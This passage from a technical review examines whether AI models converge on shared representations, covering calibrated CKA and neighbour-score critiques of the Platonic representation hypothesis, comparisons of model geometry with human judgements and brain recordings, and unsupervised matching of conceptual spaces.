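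If the widths differ, the baseline is the geometric mean of the baselines for each width. DINOv2-base, a common image model, represents each item with 768 numbers. On 1,024 items, random vectors of that width would score about 0.57 against random vectors as wide as those of the language model OpenLLaMA-3B (3,200 numbers), and about 0.62 against ones as wide as those of LLaMA-65B (8,192). The larger language model would therefore look more aligned with the image model even if the representations were only noise. Real representations concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so their baselines are lower, but chance still raises scores more for wider models. Gröger and colleagues compared image models of the same family on the same 1,024 pictures and found that the CKA explained by chance rose with the models' combined width, with a correlation of 0.88.

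The problem remains when two systems do share something. Gröger and colleagues prove that if the number of items stays fixed and the width keeps growing, the measured CKA approaches 1 however weak the true similarity is. The neighbour score avoids this problem because its baseline of *k*/(*n* − 1) does not depend on width, and RSA avoids it because it correlates distances after subtracting their average.

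Searching for the best pair of layers inflates scores further. A 12-layer image model and a 40-layer language model have 480 possible pairs of layers, and the highest of 480 chance scores is bound to be above average. Deeper models have more pairs, and when Gröger and colleagues filled the layers of two imaginary models with random numbers, the best CKA was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two. Large models are usually both wide and deep, so width and depth both inflate their raw scores.

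### Shuffling the captions

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring the chance level directly:

1. Compute the score as usual, including the search for the best pair of layers.
2. Assign the captions to the pictures at random, using the same random order for every layer, and repeat the whole calculation, search included.
3. Do this 200 times or more, and sort all the scores, real and shuffled, from lowest to highest.
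4. Take the score 95 per cent of the way up as a threshold, τ.
5. Report (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), where *s* is the real score, or zero if *s* is below τ.

Shuffling breaks every link between pictures and captions but leaves each model's width, depth and geometry unchanged. If the real CKA is 0.85 and the threshold is 0.80, the calibrated score is (0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.25, while a perfect score stays at 1.

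They then repeated the 2024 experiment on 204 pairs of image and language models. For each measure, they tested how closely the score followed the language model's capability, before and after calibration.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour score, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
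| Neighbour score, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Unbiased CKA leaves out each item's similarity to itself, the source of the noise in the calculation above. The researchers used fewer models for Procrustes because it is slow to compute.

Gröger and colleagues conclude that the apparent convergence of overall geometry came largely from the models' width and depth, but that the convergence of neighbourhoods is real. They found the same pattern when comparing video models with language models. They propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, in which capable models come to share local neighbourhoods but not a whole geometry.

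After calibration, the growth in similarity with capability mostly disappeared, but all 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both CKA and the neighbour score. A correlation of 0.45 is not zero either. Shi and colleagues report that the trend in calibrated CKA keeps its direction in both the middle layers and the last layer when the data are prepared as Huh and colleagues did. They consider global convergence an open question.

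Gröger and colleagues also argue that an item tends to have the same neighbours in different models, but not at the same distances. They used a version of CKA that registers only very short distances, and after calibration it showed no agreement for most pairs of models. This evidence seems weaker than the rest, because at such a short range nearly every item counts as similar only to itself, which may have left little to compare.

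### From a thousand pictures to 15 million

Both studies used 1,024 pictures. In a collection that small, a photograph of a red sports car may have only a few other vehicles as neighbours, and two models can place it near the same ones simply because no other picture is closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens in a larger collection. Efros, who had already objected to the Wikipedia captions, was a co-author.

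They kept the original 1,024 pictures as queries but looked for neighbours in larger and larger collections, up to a million pairs from Wikipedia and then 15 million from a general web collection. The score between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with *k* = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with *k* = 1. Moving to the web collection changed the source of the pictures as well as their number, but the score had already dropped steeply as the Wikipedia collection grew.

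A falling score would mean little if every pair of models agreed less in a larger collection, so Koepke and colleagues also compared models of the same modality. As the collection grew to a million items, two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes had the same nearest neighbour for between 59% and 62% of items, and two DINOv2 models for between 35% and 45%. Agreement between DINOv2 and CLIP, an image model trained with captions, was lower but still much steadier than for any picture–text pair. Models of the same modality thus still agree on fine detail when the collection is dense, while an image model and a language model largely do not.

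The researchers give an example of how this can happen without either model making a mistake. Given a photograph of a car and a million alternatives, the image model finds a car in the same pose. Given the caption, the language model finds another caption about the same make of car, whatever its pose, so the two models match the original to different pictures.

The drop followed the same pattern with stronger models and with the best layers chosen afresh for each collection. Replacing the Wikipedia captions with machine-written descriptions of about 500 words raised all the scores, but the scores still fell as the collection grew.

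An overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times what chance would give among 15 million items. Koepke and colleagues argue that it can't count as convergence, because identical representations would agree at every level of detail. Most of the matches they inspected at that scale were near-duplicates that their filter had missed, such as the same photograph cropped a few pixels differently.

They also tested whether the link between capability and alignment held in newer models, by fitting a line to 19 of the older language models and using it to predict the alignment of 36 recent ones. The line worked to some extent when capability was measured by text prediction or everyday common sense (*R*² of 0.49 and 0.30). For four tests of reasoning and knowledge, it did worse than guessing the recent models' average alignment (*R*² between −0.58 and −1.75). Newer models scored higher on these tests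 but were no closer to DINOv2. The result was similar for models trained only to predict text, so fine-tuning doesn't explain it.

### Local or merely coarse

Koepke and colleagues found that one version of the neighbour score stays about the same as the collection grows from a thousand items to a million. In this version, *k* grows with the collection so that it always covers the nearest 1 per cent, and better language models again score higher. But 1 per cent of a million is 10,000 pictures, so agreement at that level may mean only that both models put vehicles with vehicles.

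Koepke and colleagues' main dispute with Gröger and colleagues is over whether the "local" agreement that survived calibration is really local. In a collection of 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1 per cent, so Koepke and colleagues argue that this is coarse agreement about categories and that the local and global results reflect the same overlap. They add that the short Wikipedia captions had already lowered the scores before calibration. As machine-written captions for the same pictures got longer, calibrated CKA rose from 0.66 to 0.82, and RSA from 0.48 to 0.64.

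The two teams' measurements are compatible. Gröger and colleagues tried values of *k* from 10 to 100, which only made their test coarser. Their result therefore can't show that neighbourhoods match in a dense collection, and Koepke and colleagues found that they mostly don't. But Koepke and colleagues overstate the calibrated results when they say that global alignment vanished, because only its growth with capability largely vanished.

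An experiment by Koepke and colleagues shows that a falling neighbour score does not always mean weaker alignment. They gave each picture several captions, or each caption several pictures. As they added versions, the score with *k* = 10 dropped from about 0.11 or 0.12 to about 0.01, although CKA and RSA, which compare overall geometry, stayed nearly flat on the same data. The score fell because the extra pictures for one caption became each other's near neighbours, while the captions' neighbours still came from other items.

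So the case for "coarse" needs evidence from other measures too. Koepke and colleagues looked for such evidence in ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, using long captions for each photograph. They took the agreement between good image models as the level one could hope for. Image–text pairs reached 83 to 92 per cent of that level on CKA but only 51 to 58 per cent on RSA.

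They traced the gap by reducing each model's space to its few directions of greatest variance. With three directions, the RSA score between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75. It fell to 0.55 when they restored the rest, while CKA barely changed, because those three directions made up 80 per cent of its weight. Models of the same modality agreed on the other directions, so those directions were not noise. Lampinen and colleagues had warned of this bias, which here appears in full-sized models, and the dominant directions happen to be the ones on which image and text models agree.

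The same data also suggest that the agreement between images and text is not only coarse. Within a single class, among pictures of the same kind of thing, the image–text RSA reached 77 to 85 per cent of the benchmark. Between class averages it was 0.79, about 84 per cent of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of image models. Relative to the agreement among image models, images and text therefore agree roughly as well within categories as between them. They share some of the finer order, but not enough for an item to have the same ten nearest neighbours out of a million in both. A message about a machine's state that relied on a shared geometry could therefore convey the kind of thing fairly reliably, but a distinction as fine as whether an X-ray shows a chest drain much less reliably.

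### What defenders of the hypothesis can answer

Defenders of the original hypothesis can accept most of these findings. Gröger and colleagues say that their version "refines rather than refutes" it, because models that shared a whole geometry would also share neighbourhoods. That is true, but it means shared neighbourhoods support both hypotheses equally and give no reason to prefer the stronger one.

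Another reply is that the tests have not yet scaled language and image models together. Koepke and colleagues compared new language models with image models from the DINOv2 family. They acknowledge that a fixed image model may itself limit alignment, and leave joint scaling to future work. If alignment rose again with better image models, the apparent plateau would reflect DINOv2's limits more than a limit on convergence.

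Huh and colleagues had also offered an explanation for low scores, which is that missing information limits how well models can align. In their test, more detailed captions aligned better with the pictures. Koepke and colleagues confirmed this but found that the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words, when agreement between image and text models was still well below agreement among image models. They conclude that the two kinds of model organise the same information differently.

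A defender could still object that testing a language model with long captions does not change the text it was trained on. The proof requires the training text and images to have the same co-occurrence statistics, and ordinary text doesn't match images in this way. People rarely write that grass is green or that a dog has four legs, because readers already know it. On this view, the gap reflects what people choose to write about, and it might close for a model trained on text that described everything.

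That defence protects the proof, but if missing information in the training data can explain any shortfall, the hypothesis predicts little about models trained on the text and images that people actually produce. Some critics think the hypothesis is unclear even as a statement about the endpoint. Ramidi and Scharp object that representations could not converge to a probability distribution over events, because such a distribution is not a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations between spaces cannot settle what a representation is about.

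## How closely AI geometry matches human judgements and brain activity

A geometry that AI models share is useful to a radiologist only if it is also close to her own. AI geometry matches people's similarity judgements and recordings of their brain activity better than chance, but the match is far from complete. Some of the best-known brain results turned out to depend on how the researchers had divided their data.

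### Judgements about objects

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave AI models the odd-one-out task that Hebart and colleagues had given to people. They collected 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects, about as many choices as the human collection contains, and fitted 66 numbers, or dimensions, to each object. Ramidi and Scharp identify the models as ChatGPT-3.5, which handles only text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also takes images. Both are now several generations old. The objects formed clusters like those in the human geometry, and many of the dimensions were easy to name. The dimensions also aligned with activity in brain regions that respond mainly to bodies, faces or places. According to Xinhua (2025), the models that take images agreed with people's choices better than the text-only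 ones.

This geometry, however, comes from the models' answers, not their activations. A model can learn from human writing which things people group together and answer accordingly, however its internal vectors are arranged. The result shows that these models could reproduce human groupings when asked, but a message about an internal state depends on the internal geometry.

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) compares people's judgements with vectors derived from language models. Predictions of people's odd-one-out choices based on the vectors fell short of the 68 per cent ceiling, and the vectors differed from people's judgements on visually grounded dimensions. This may be partly because the people judged photographs, while the models had only text.

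In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues studied VGG-16, an image recogniser from 2014, using 24,102 photographs of 1,854 objects. For each trio of photographs, they took the inner product of each pair of vectors from the network's second-to-last layer. The pair with the largest product counted as the most similar, and the remaining photograph as the odd one out. They derived 70 dimensions from 20 million such choices, and 68 from human choices about the same objects.

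Two experts then labelled each dimension as semantic (such as "food-related"), visual (such as "round" or "green"), mixed or unclear, without knowing whether it came from people or from a network. Semantic dimensions dominated in people, while visual and mixed dimensions dominated in VGG-16. Four other networks also showed a visual bias. The bias was smaller in CLIP, which was trained with captions, but still present.

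The human and VGG-16 geometries correlated at 0.55 under representational similarity analysis (RSA). The best-matched pairs of dimensions correlated at up to 0.80, but even these differed. For example, both systems had a dimension that seemed to stand for animals. In people it was consistently high for animals, while in the network it was very low for some animals and high for cages and wire mesh.

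The usual checks had not revealed this difference. When Mahner and colleagues generated images to score as high as possible on a dimension, the images fitted its label. When they changed an object's colour, shape or background, the scores mostly moved as expected. A person told that the network relied on an "animal-related" property would therefore have good reason to believe it but would still make wrong predictions about an empty cage.

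In a sizeable fraction of trios, people and the network picked the same odd one out, but different dimensions determined their choices, so agreement in behaviour did not show that their representations matched.

### Which dimensions models share with people

VGG-16 is a single old network, so its cages and mesh could be a peculiarity of its own. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked for dimensions that recur across 162 vision models. They showed each model 22,248 photographs, twelve for each of the 1,854 objects, and built a table *S* of similarities between 0 and 1. They then looked for 50 non-negative numbers per photograph that would reproduce the table:

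*S*ᵢⱼ ≈ Σₖ *W*ᵢₖ*W*ⱼₖ

Here *W*ᵢₖ is the score of photograph *i* on dimension *k*. If a dog scored 0.8 on an animal dimension and 0.1 on a brown one, and a cat scored 0.7 and 0.2, their similarity would be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.58. Scores can't be negative, so one dimension can't cancel another, which tends to make dimensions easier to interpret.

The researchers measured how widely each dimension recurs by pairing the 50 dimensions of each model one-to-one with those of every other model. They averaged the squared cosine between a dimension and its 161 partners, and corrected the result so that chance agreement gives 0. The 8,100 dimensions scored between 0.0003 and 0.54. Repeated runs of the analysis on a single model agreed at about 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimension reached only 64 per cent of that practical maximum.

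Online volunteers looked at the top-scoring photographs for 1,059 of these dimensions. They found no interpretable pattern in 78 per cent of the dimensions least shared across models, compared with 4 per cent of the most shared. Of the most shared dimensions, 80 per cent reflected an object or concept, alone or with a visual property.

Mahner and colleagues removed each model's dimensions one at a time and measured how much worse the remaining ones reproduced the similarity table. The loss was unrelated to how widely the dimension recurred across models (a typical correlation of 0.08 within a model). Dimensions that only one model has, and that people mostly can't name, shape its geometry as much as the shared ones do. A machine that reported only the shared dimensions would be easy to understand but would leave out much of its geometry.

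The more widely shared dimensions fit human judgements better. Models with more of them predicted human odd-one-out choices better, with a correlation of 0.76 across models. Part of that correlation may reflect the difference between the other models and 25 that had each learned one narrow visual task and scored low on shared dimensions. Comparing dimensions within each model avoids this problem. When the researchers split every model's dimensions into a more shared half and a less shared half, the more shared half predicted 42 per cent of human choices and the less shared half 37 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

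Both figures are much closer to chance than to the ceiling of about 68 per cent. But nobody had adjusted the dimensions to fit the human data, and weighting some more heavily would probably raise both figures. Further training on human similarity judgements made the dimensions more widely shared in eight of the nine models tested.

Among these vision models, the more accurate and larger ones were not more alike in this sense. The average score of a model's dimensions had almost no correlation with its accuracy on ImageNet (−0.04) or its number of weights (0.08). This seems to conflict with the prediction by Huh and colleagues that models become more alike as they become more capable, although the two studies measured similarity in different ways. The new study used only photographs of everyday objects, and most of its models had learned tasks that people find useful, which may have made them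 more human-like than vision models in general.

Another difficulty is that a good fit to human choices is weak evidence that a model has human geometry. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* shows this with simulated people. The researchers fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human odd-one-out judgements, using a linear map for each. They then generated artificial choices from one model at a time, refitted all 20 to those choices, and checked whether the model that had produced them fitted best. Even with millions of artificial choices, it did so less than 80 per cent of the time, so the best-fitting model can be the wrong one even when the right one is among the candidates.

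### Predicting brain activity for new words

Brain recordings don't depend on what people choose to report. Goldstein, Grinstein-Dabush and colleagues (2024) recorded brain activity from three people with epilepsy while they listened to a 30-minute podcast (*Alignment of brain embeddings and artificial contextual embeddings in natural language*). Between them, the patients had 81 electrodes in the inferior frontal gyrus, a region involved in language. For each word, the researchers combined the activity at all 81 electrodes around the time of the word into one vector. They compared these vectors with the ones that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, computes from each word and the words before it.

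Their main safeguard was to test only on words that had played no part in the fitting:

1. They chose one occurrence of each different word in the podcast, which gave 1,100 words.
2. They reduced GPT-2's vector for each word from 1,600 numbers to 50.
3. They divided the words into ten blocks, each from a continuous stretch of the podcast.
4. They fitted a linear map from GPT-2's vectors to the brain vectors on nine blocks, or 990 words.
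5. They used the map to predict the brain vectors for the remaining 110 words, and compared the predictions with the recordings.

If "monkey" was a test word, the map was built without any recordings of "monkey". The predictions still correlated with the recordings in all three patients, most strongly about 200 milliseconds after the word began. The correlation was close to zero when the researchers mismatched words and vectors, and they found no significant correlation in a neighbouring region that mainly controls movement.

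Goldstein and colleagues tested whether the map succeeded only by treating each test word as a similar word from the training blocks, such as "monkey" as "baboon". When they replaced each test word's vector with that of the most similar training word, the predictions got worse, so the map had captured something about the particular word. Predictions also got worse with vectors from GloVe, an older method that gives a word the same vector in every sentence. The brain vectors therefore seem to reflect context as well as word meaning.

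The researchers describe their finding as "common geometric patterns", and some algebra shows what kind of geometry a linear map can reveal. With 990 training words and only 50 dimensions, GPT-2's vector for a new word can be written as a weighted mix of the training vectors, *x* = Σ*a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. If *W* is the fitted map, the prediction is

*xW* = Σ*a*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ*W*),

which is the same mix of the predicted brain vectors for the training words. The prediction succeeds when the brain combines those words in roughly the same proportions. Since a regression can also undo stretching, the experiment supports the claim that the spaces are translatable more directly than the claim that their geometries are similar.

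### What else a brain score can pick up

Three patients and one podcast are a small sample, but many other studies also compare language models with brains. A "brain score" measures how well a model's vectors predict brain activity. The most cited study, by Schrimpf and colleagues in 2021, tested 43 models on three datasets. GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, did best, and in one dataset it appeared to explain all the variance that was not noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better, and even untrained models did surprisingly well.

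A group at the University of California, Los Angeles, reanalysed the same data in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) and *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026). The group traced much of the original result to how Schrimpf and colleagues had split the data between fitting and testing.

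In the main dataset, people in a scanner read passages of three or four sentences. Schrimpf and colleagues split the sentences randomly, so some sentences from a passage were used for fitting and others for testing. Brain signals change slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to language, so two sentences read within seconds of each other produce similar recordings even if their meanings differ. A model can therefore score well just by giving neighbouring sentences similar vectors.

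The Los Angeles group built a model that contains no language to show how well responses can be predicted when sentences from the same passage are split between the fitting and test sets. The model gives each passage its own set of dimensions, and sentences close together in a passage get similar numbers. With two passages of two sentences each, the vectors might be (1, 0.6, 0, 0) and (0.6, 1, 0, 0) for the first passage, and (0, 0, 1, 0.6) and (0, 0, 0.6, 1) for the second. If the model is fitted to the first sentence of each passage, the regression with the smallest weights predicts that the response to a passage's second sentence will be 1.2/1.36, or 88 per cent, of the response to its first, with both measured from the average. If a whole passage is held out, the model can predict only the average, because that passage's vectors share no nonzero dimensions with those of the other passages.

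On shuffled data, this model did about as well as GPT2-XL or better in all three datasets. To find out how far the two were explaining the same activity, the researchers calculated

overlap = 1 − (*R*² of both together − *R*² of the simple model) / *R*² of GPT2-XL.

For example, if the simple model explained 3 per cent of the variance, GPT2-XL 4 per cent and both together 5 per cent, the overlap would be 1 − (5 − 3)/4, or 50 per cent. The table gives the overlaps that Hadidi and colleagues found. For the last column, they held out whole passages, sentences or stories, and used simple features of the text instead of the model without language.

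| Dataset | Overlap with the model without language, shuffled data | Overlap with simple features, continuous blocks held out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people reading passages, fMRI | over 80% | over 85% (position, word rate and GloVe) |
| 5 people reading 52 sentences, electrodes | over 50% | over 80% (position and word rate) |
| 5 people listening to 8 stories, fMRI | nearly 100% | nearly 100% (position and word rate) |

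Position is where a word or sentence comes in its sentence, passage or story, and word rate is the number of words in one measurement. Adding GPT2-XL to the simple features significantly improved prediction in only about 3.4 per cent of voxels in the first dataset and 4.7 per cent of electrodes in the second. It improved prediction nowhere in the third dataset, where Feghhi and colleagues had found that GPT2-XL predicted the recordings no better than chance.

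The other findings of 2021 also changed. Position and word rate accounted for more than 98 per cent of what an untrained GPT2-XL explained, which removes the main reason for thinking that its design made it brain-like. Among models that use context, better next-word prediction no longer went with a significantly higher brain score. In the first dataset, the early and late layers scored highest with shuffled data, but the middle layers scored highest with whole passages held out.

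There is still evidence of a match with word meaning. Feghhi and colleagues added features step by step in the two experiments that make up the first dataset. Sentence length and position overlapped with 39 and 61 per cent of the brain activity that GPT2-XL explained. Adding a fixed vector for each word raised this to 81 and 90 per cent. Word vectors are an uninteresting explanation of how the brain processes sentences, but they are themselves a geometry of meaning, so the part of the score they add is evidence of a match between machine and brain.

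However, GPT2-XL alone explained only about 3 to 4 per cent of the variance in these recordings, though much of the total must be noise that no model could predict. Hadidi and colleagues also found that position and word rate also explained about 55 per cent of the variance that GloVe explained, and that adding GloVe to these two features significantly improved predictions in only 7.6 per cent of voxels.

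Overlap doesn't establish the cause either. In the electrode dataset, activity rises over the course of a sentence, which earlier work had linked to people building up the sentence's meaning. Hadidi and colleagues say they can't tell whether a word's position in the sentence predicts the brain's response because the brain tracks position or because something about the language changes with it.

### A reply from the electrode researchers

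Samuel Nastase, a co-author of the podcast study, responded to the 2025 preprint of the reanalysis in *Open reviews* (2025). He accepted that shuffling had undermined core results in the 2021 study, but warned readers against dismissing the whole field. His own group had used continuous blocks, as had several others he checked. In their later review, Hadidi and colleagues found shuffled data in only one of 28 studies that used other brain datasets, which supports his warning.

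Nastase also considered the three datasets unusual. They are small, two of them contain isolated sentences or short passages instead of natural stories, and the analysis covered only voxels that respond more to sentences than to nonsense words. He pointed to a study that did find a link between next-word prediction and brain scores, using two kinds of recording with about 100 people in each.

The preprint, *Illusions of Alignment*, attributed the interesting connections in these datasets largely to "fragile methodologies and overlooked confounds". The published 2026 version more cautiously says that some apparent alignment arose this way. It limits its conclusions to the three datasets and acknowledges that larger studies of natural stories often find the link with next-word prediction.

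The main criticism doesn't apply to Goldstein and colleagues, because they held out continuous blocks and new words. Their result could still depend partly on context, because GPT-2's vector for the first word of a test block also reflects the preceding words, which belong to a training block. Nastase himself lists resetting the context at the boundaries between blocks as a stricter test.

*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* separately supports the view that the match is real. It found correlations between language models and fMRI recordings that persisted with fewer dimensions and with a different similarity measure, and that were specific to models trained on human language. If word position alone produced the match, models trained on other kinds of sequences should show it too.

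For language, there is good evidence that machine vectors and brain activity are related, probably most strongly for the meanings of individual words. It is less certain which features the brain shares with a model's representation of a whole sentence, although a message about a machine's reasoning would usually depend on these shared features.

### What vision models leave unexplained

Vision researchers can record directly from single neurons in monkeys, but Mineault reports that artificial networks still account for only about half the variance of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a figure that has hardly changed in ten years. More capable networks don't seem to match these neurons any better. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found that networks above roughly 70 per cent accuracy predict them less well than some less accurate networks do. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) found that as training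 data increases, the match with behaviour keeps improving while the match with neurons levels off. A defender of the Platonic hypothesis would have expected both to keep improving.

Muzellec and Kar (2026) tried to predict the units of artificial networks from neurons, which Mineault reports was harder than predicting neurons from units. Muzellec and Kar interpret this to mean that the networks contain dimensions that the brain lacks. Recordings sample only a tiny part of a brain region, so some of those units may match neurons that nobody recorded. But incomplete sampling can't easily explain why units were more predictable in networks trained to withstand small, deliberate distortions of an image. This difference suggests that some of the unmatched dimensions are fragile features that networks learn in ordinary training and brains don't use.

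The second mismatch is worse for communication, because the machine's decision may depend on a dimension the person has no concept for. Translating that dimension into her nearest concept will mislead her.

Matching one model layer to one brain region can also hide differences. *Only Brains Align with Brains* uses a stricter test based on relations between regions. If one visual region resembles a second closely and a third only slightly, a model layer that truly matches the first should resemble the other two in the same proportions. These patterns of resemblance were highly stable across people, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them. Models that looked equally good when matched to a single region differed sharply on this test.

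Some of the match between AI systems and brains may owe little to learning. Kazemian and colleagues reported in 2025 that untrained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, can rival trained ones at predicting activity in visual cortex. If so, a high brain score is poor evidence that machine and brain learned the same things from the same world. Part of the score may come from a design that suits images in general and a regression that picks out whichever random features are useful.

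In the 2026 study by Mahner and colleagues, untrained networks scored close to zero on the dimensions that recur across trained models. A network's design alone may be enough to predict a good deal of brain activity, but the dimensions that people can name seem to require training. Those dimensions are therefore better evidence of shared learning than brain scores are.

### How much people differ from one another

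People differ even in what they mean by ordinary words, but these comparisons mostly treat human geometry as the same for everyone. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked people how similar concepts were and which features each one had. They grouped people whose answers followed the same pattern, then estimated how many such groups exist in the population, using a statistical method that ecologists use to estimate the number of species in a forest from the ones they have caught.

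The estimate was at least ten to thirty variants of meaning for a common noun. If ten variants were equally common, two people chosen at random would share one 10 per cent of the time. Some variants are probably much more common than others, which would make agreement more frequent. The estimate is consistent with the wide gap Simkova and colleagues found between averaged and individual similarity tables.

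People understand one another despite these differences, so a machine doesn't need to match its listener's geometry perfectly to be understood. Because people differ, a model that doesn't fully match one person's judgements may still match them as closely as another person's would. A fair test would compare the distance between machine and person with the distance between two people.

But Marti and colleagues also found that people tend to believe, wrongly, that others mean the same thing by a word as they do. Someone who reads that a network relied on an "animal-related" property will probably assume that the word means what she would mean by it. If another person made a puzzling remark about a cage, she might ask what he meant, but a one-word label gives her no reason to ask.

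## Translating between two spaces without a dictionary

Every similarity score described so far depends on knowing which items in the two spaces correspond. If one of the two tables of distances had no labels, a researcher could recover them by reordering its rows until the distances match those in the other table, as long as the two geometries are alike enough.

This is a stricter test than a similarity score, because the correct pairing has to fit better than every other pairing. In the earlier example with five items, systems A and B scored 0.96 on one version of RSA, even though B swaps the dog and the lion. A search without labels would match A's dog with B's lion and find a perfect fit.

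The test also matters for communication because people can fit a translation map with paired examples only if they already know what some of the machine's states stand for. If geometry alone could supply the pairs, they would not need that knowledge.

### Searching for the pairing

Let *D*(*i*, *j*) be the distance between items *i* and *j* in one space, let *D*′ be the distances in the other space, and let π(*i*) be the partner that a pairing gives to item *i*. The cost of the pairing is

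cost(π) = Σ [*D*(*i*, *j*) − *D*′(π(*i*), π(*j*))]²,

added up over all pairs of items. Mathematicians call the search for the cheapest pairing a quadratic assignment problem, because each term depends on two partners at once. Whether "dog" belongs with a certain group of pictures depends on which group goes to "cat". Ten items allow 3.6 million pairings, which a computer can check one by one. Twenty items allow more than two billion billion, and nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly.

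Gromov–Wasserstein matching uses the same kind of cost but can divide an item among several partners. If Γ(*i*, *k*) is the share of item *i* that goes to item *k*, the program looks for the shares that minimise

Σ [*D*(*i*, *j*) − *D*′(*k*, *l*)]² Γ(*i*, *k*) Γ(*j*, *l*).

Because shares can change gradually, the program can start from a rough guess and improve it in small steps. But it can stop at a matching that no small step improves, even though a very different one would fit much better.

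### The symmetry problem

Even a perfect search fails if several pairings fit equally well, as they did for the dog, cat, car and truck in the first toy table. For example, suppose four concepts lie at the corners of a rectangle, with A at (0, 0), B at (4, 0), C at (4, 3) and D at (0, 3). The sides are 4 and 3 long, and both diagonals are 5. Of the 24 ways to pair these concepts with those in an identical copy, four match every distance exactly.

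| Pairing | Partner of A | Partner of B | Partner of C | Partner of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | A | B | C | D |
| Flipped left to right | B | A | D | C |
| Flipped top to bottom | D | C | B | A |
| Turned by half a circle | C | D | A | B |

The other 20 pairings all produce mismatched distances. Swapping only A and B, for example, matches sides of length 3 with diagonals of length 5 in four places, so the squared differences add up to 4 × 2² = 16. We can therefore use the distances to rule out most pairings, but not to distinguish the correct one from the other three in the table.

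If we add a fifth concept, E, at (1, 1), its distances to A, B, C and D are about 1.4, 3.2, 3.6 and 2.2. Because these are all different, only the correct pairing still fits perfectly. If E were at (2, 1) instead, it would lie on the rectangle's vertical axis of symmetry, and the left-to-right flip would still fit perfectly. At the centre of the rectangle, E would rule out none of the wrong pairings.

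Two real geometries never match exactly, so the asymmetry also has to be larger than the mismatch. Suppose E is at (1.9, 1.4) in one space and at (2.1, 1.4) in the other. These positions are only 0.2 apart, but they are mirror images, so the left-to-right flip now fits perfectly, better than the correct pairing does.

### Why more concepts can make matching easier

*Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (Roads and Love, 2019) defines a misleading mapping as a wrong pairing that fits better than the correct one. Roads and Love built spaces of concepts from web text, a collection of annotated photographs and a collection of sounds. They sampled up to 10,000 pairings at each level of accuracy, without searching for the best one, and tested whether more accurate pairings had higher RSA scores. For text and photographs, the correlation between accuracy and score rose with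 the number of concepts, from 0.16 with 10 to 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300.

Counting the distances helps explain this. Ten items have 45 distances between them, and singling out one of the 3.6 million possible pairings takes about 22 bits of information, so there are about two distances per bit. With 300 items, there are 44,850 distances and singling out one pairing takes about 2,040 bits. That is about 22 distances per bit, so each concept has many more relations that set it apart from the others.

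A correlation of 0.98 doesn't guarantee that the best-scoring pairing is the correct one. Roads and Love also scored how often wrong pairings beat the right one, on a scale from 0 (always) to 1 (never). This happened less often when they used more concepts or added the sounds, but it still happened. With ten concepts, the score was 0.50 for text and photographs, and 0.61 with the sounds added. With 59 concepts, the scores were 0.945 and 0.954.

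The mistakes would tend to be between similar concepts. Swapping two concepts within a group, such as two fruits, lowered the RSA score by an average of 0.16 per cent, compared with 1.31 per cent for concepts from different groups, such as a fruit and a musical instrument. A little noise could therefore hide the difference between an apple and a pear. Similarly, Koepke and colleagues found that image and text models agree much less on close neighbours in large collections.

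A few known pairs can serve the same purpose as the fifth point in the rectangle. Ramidi and Scharp describe Aho and colleagues' model of word learning, which matches two new words with two new images using only their similarities to concepts whose words and images are already paired. Its matches were correct about 80 per cent of the time with 21 known concepts and about 90 per cent with 83, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

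### Matching pictures with words

Roads and Love measured how much information the distances contain, while Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, searched for the pairing itself. They averaged an image model's vectors over many pictures of each class, such as cats or aeroplanes, and did the same with a language model's vectors for several phrases about the class. They then matched the two sets of averages using only the distances within each set.

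With ten classes, most image models scored above the 10 per cent accuracy expected from random matching. DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, did best. It reached 80 per cent on one ten-class collection and 100 per cent on another, paired with a different language model each time.

A comparison of search programs shows that an approximate search can produce a fairly good fit that is mostly wrong. On one ten-class problem, the best pairing had a mismatch score of 0.32 and was entirely correct. A faster program reached a score of 0.55, well below the average of 1.81 for random pairings, but matched only 38 per cent of the classes correctly.

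For larger problems, Schnaus and colleagues took classes from two collections of 100. They used the correct pairing to select the sets of classes whose distances agreed best, then hid the pairing and searched for it. Accuracy fell for larger sets, but many sets of fewer than 40 classes gave accurate matches. Some sets of that size can therefore be matched from geometry alone, though the experiment doesn't show that anyone could find those sets without knowing the pairing, or that an arbitrary set would work.

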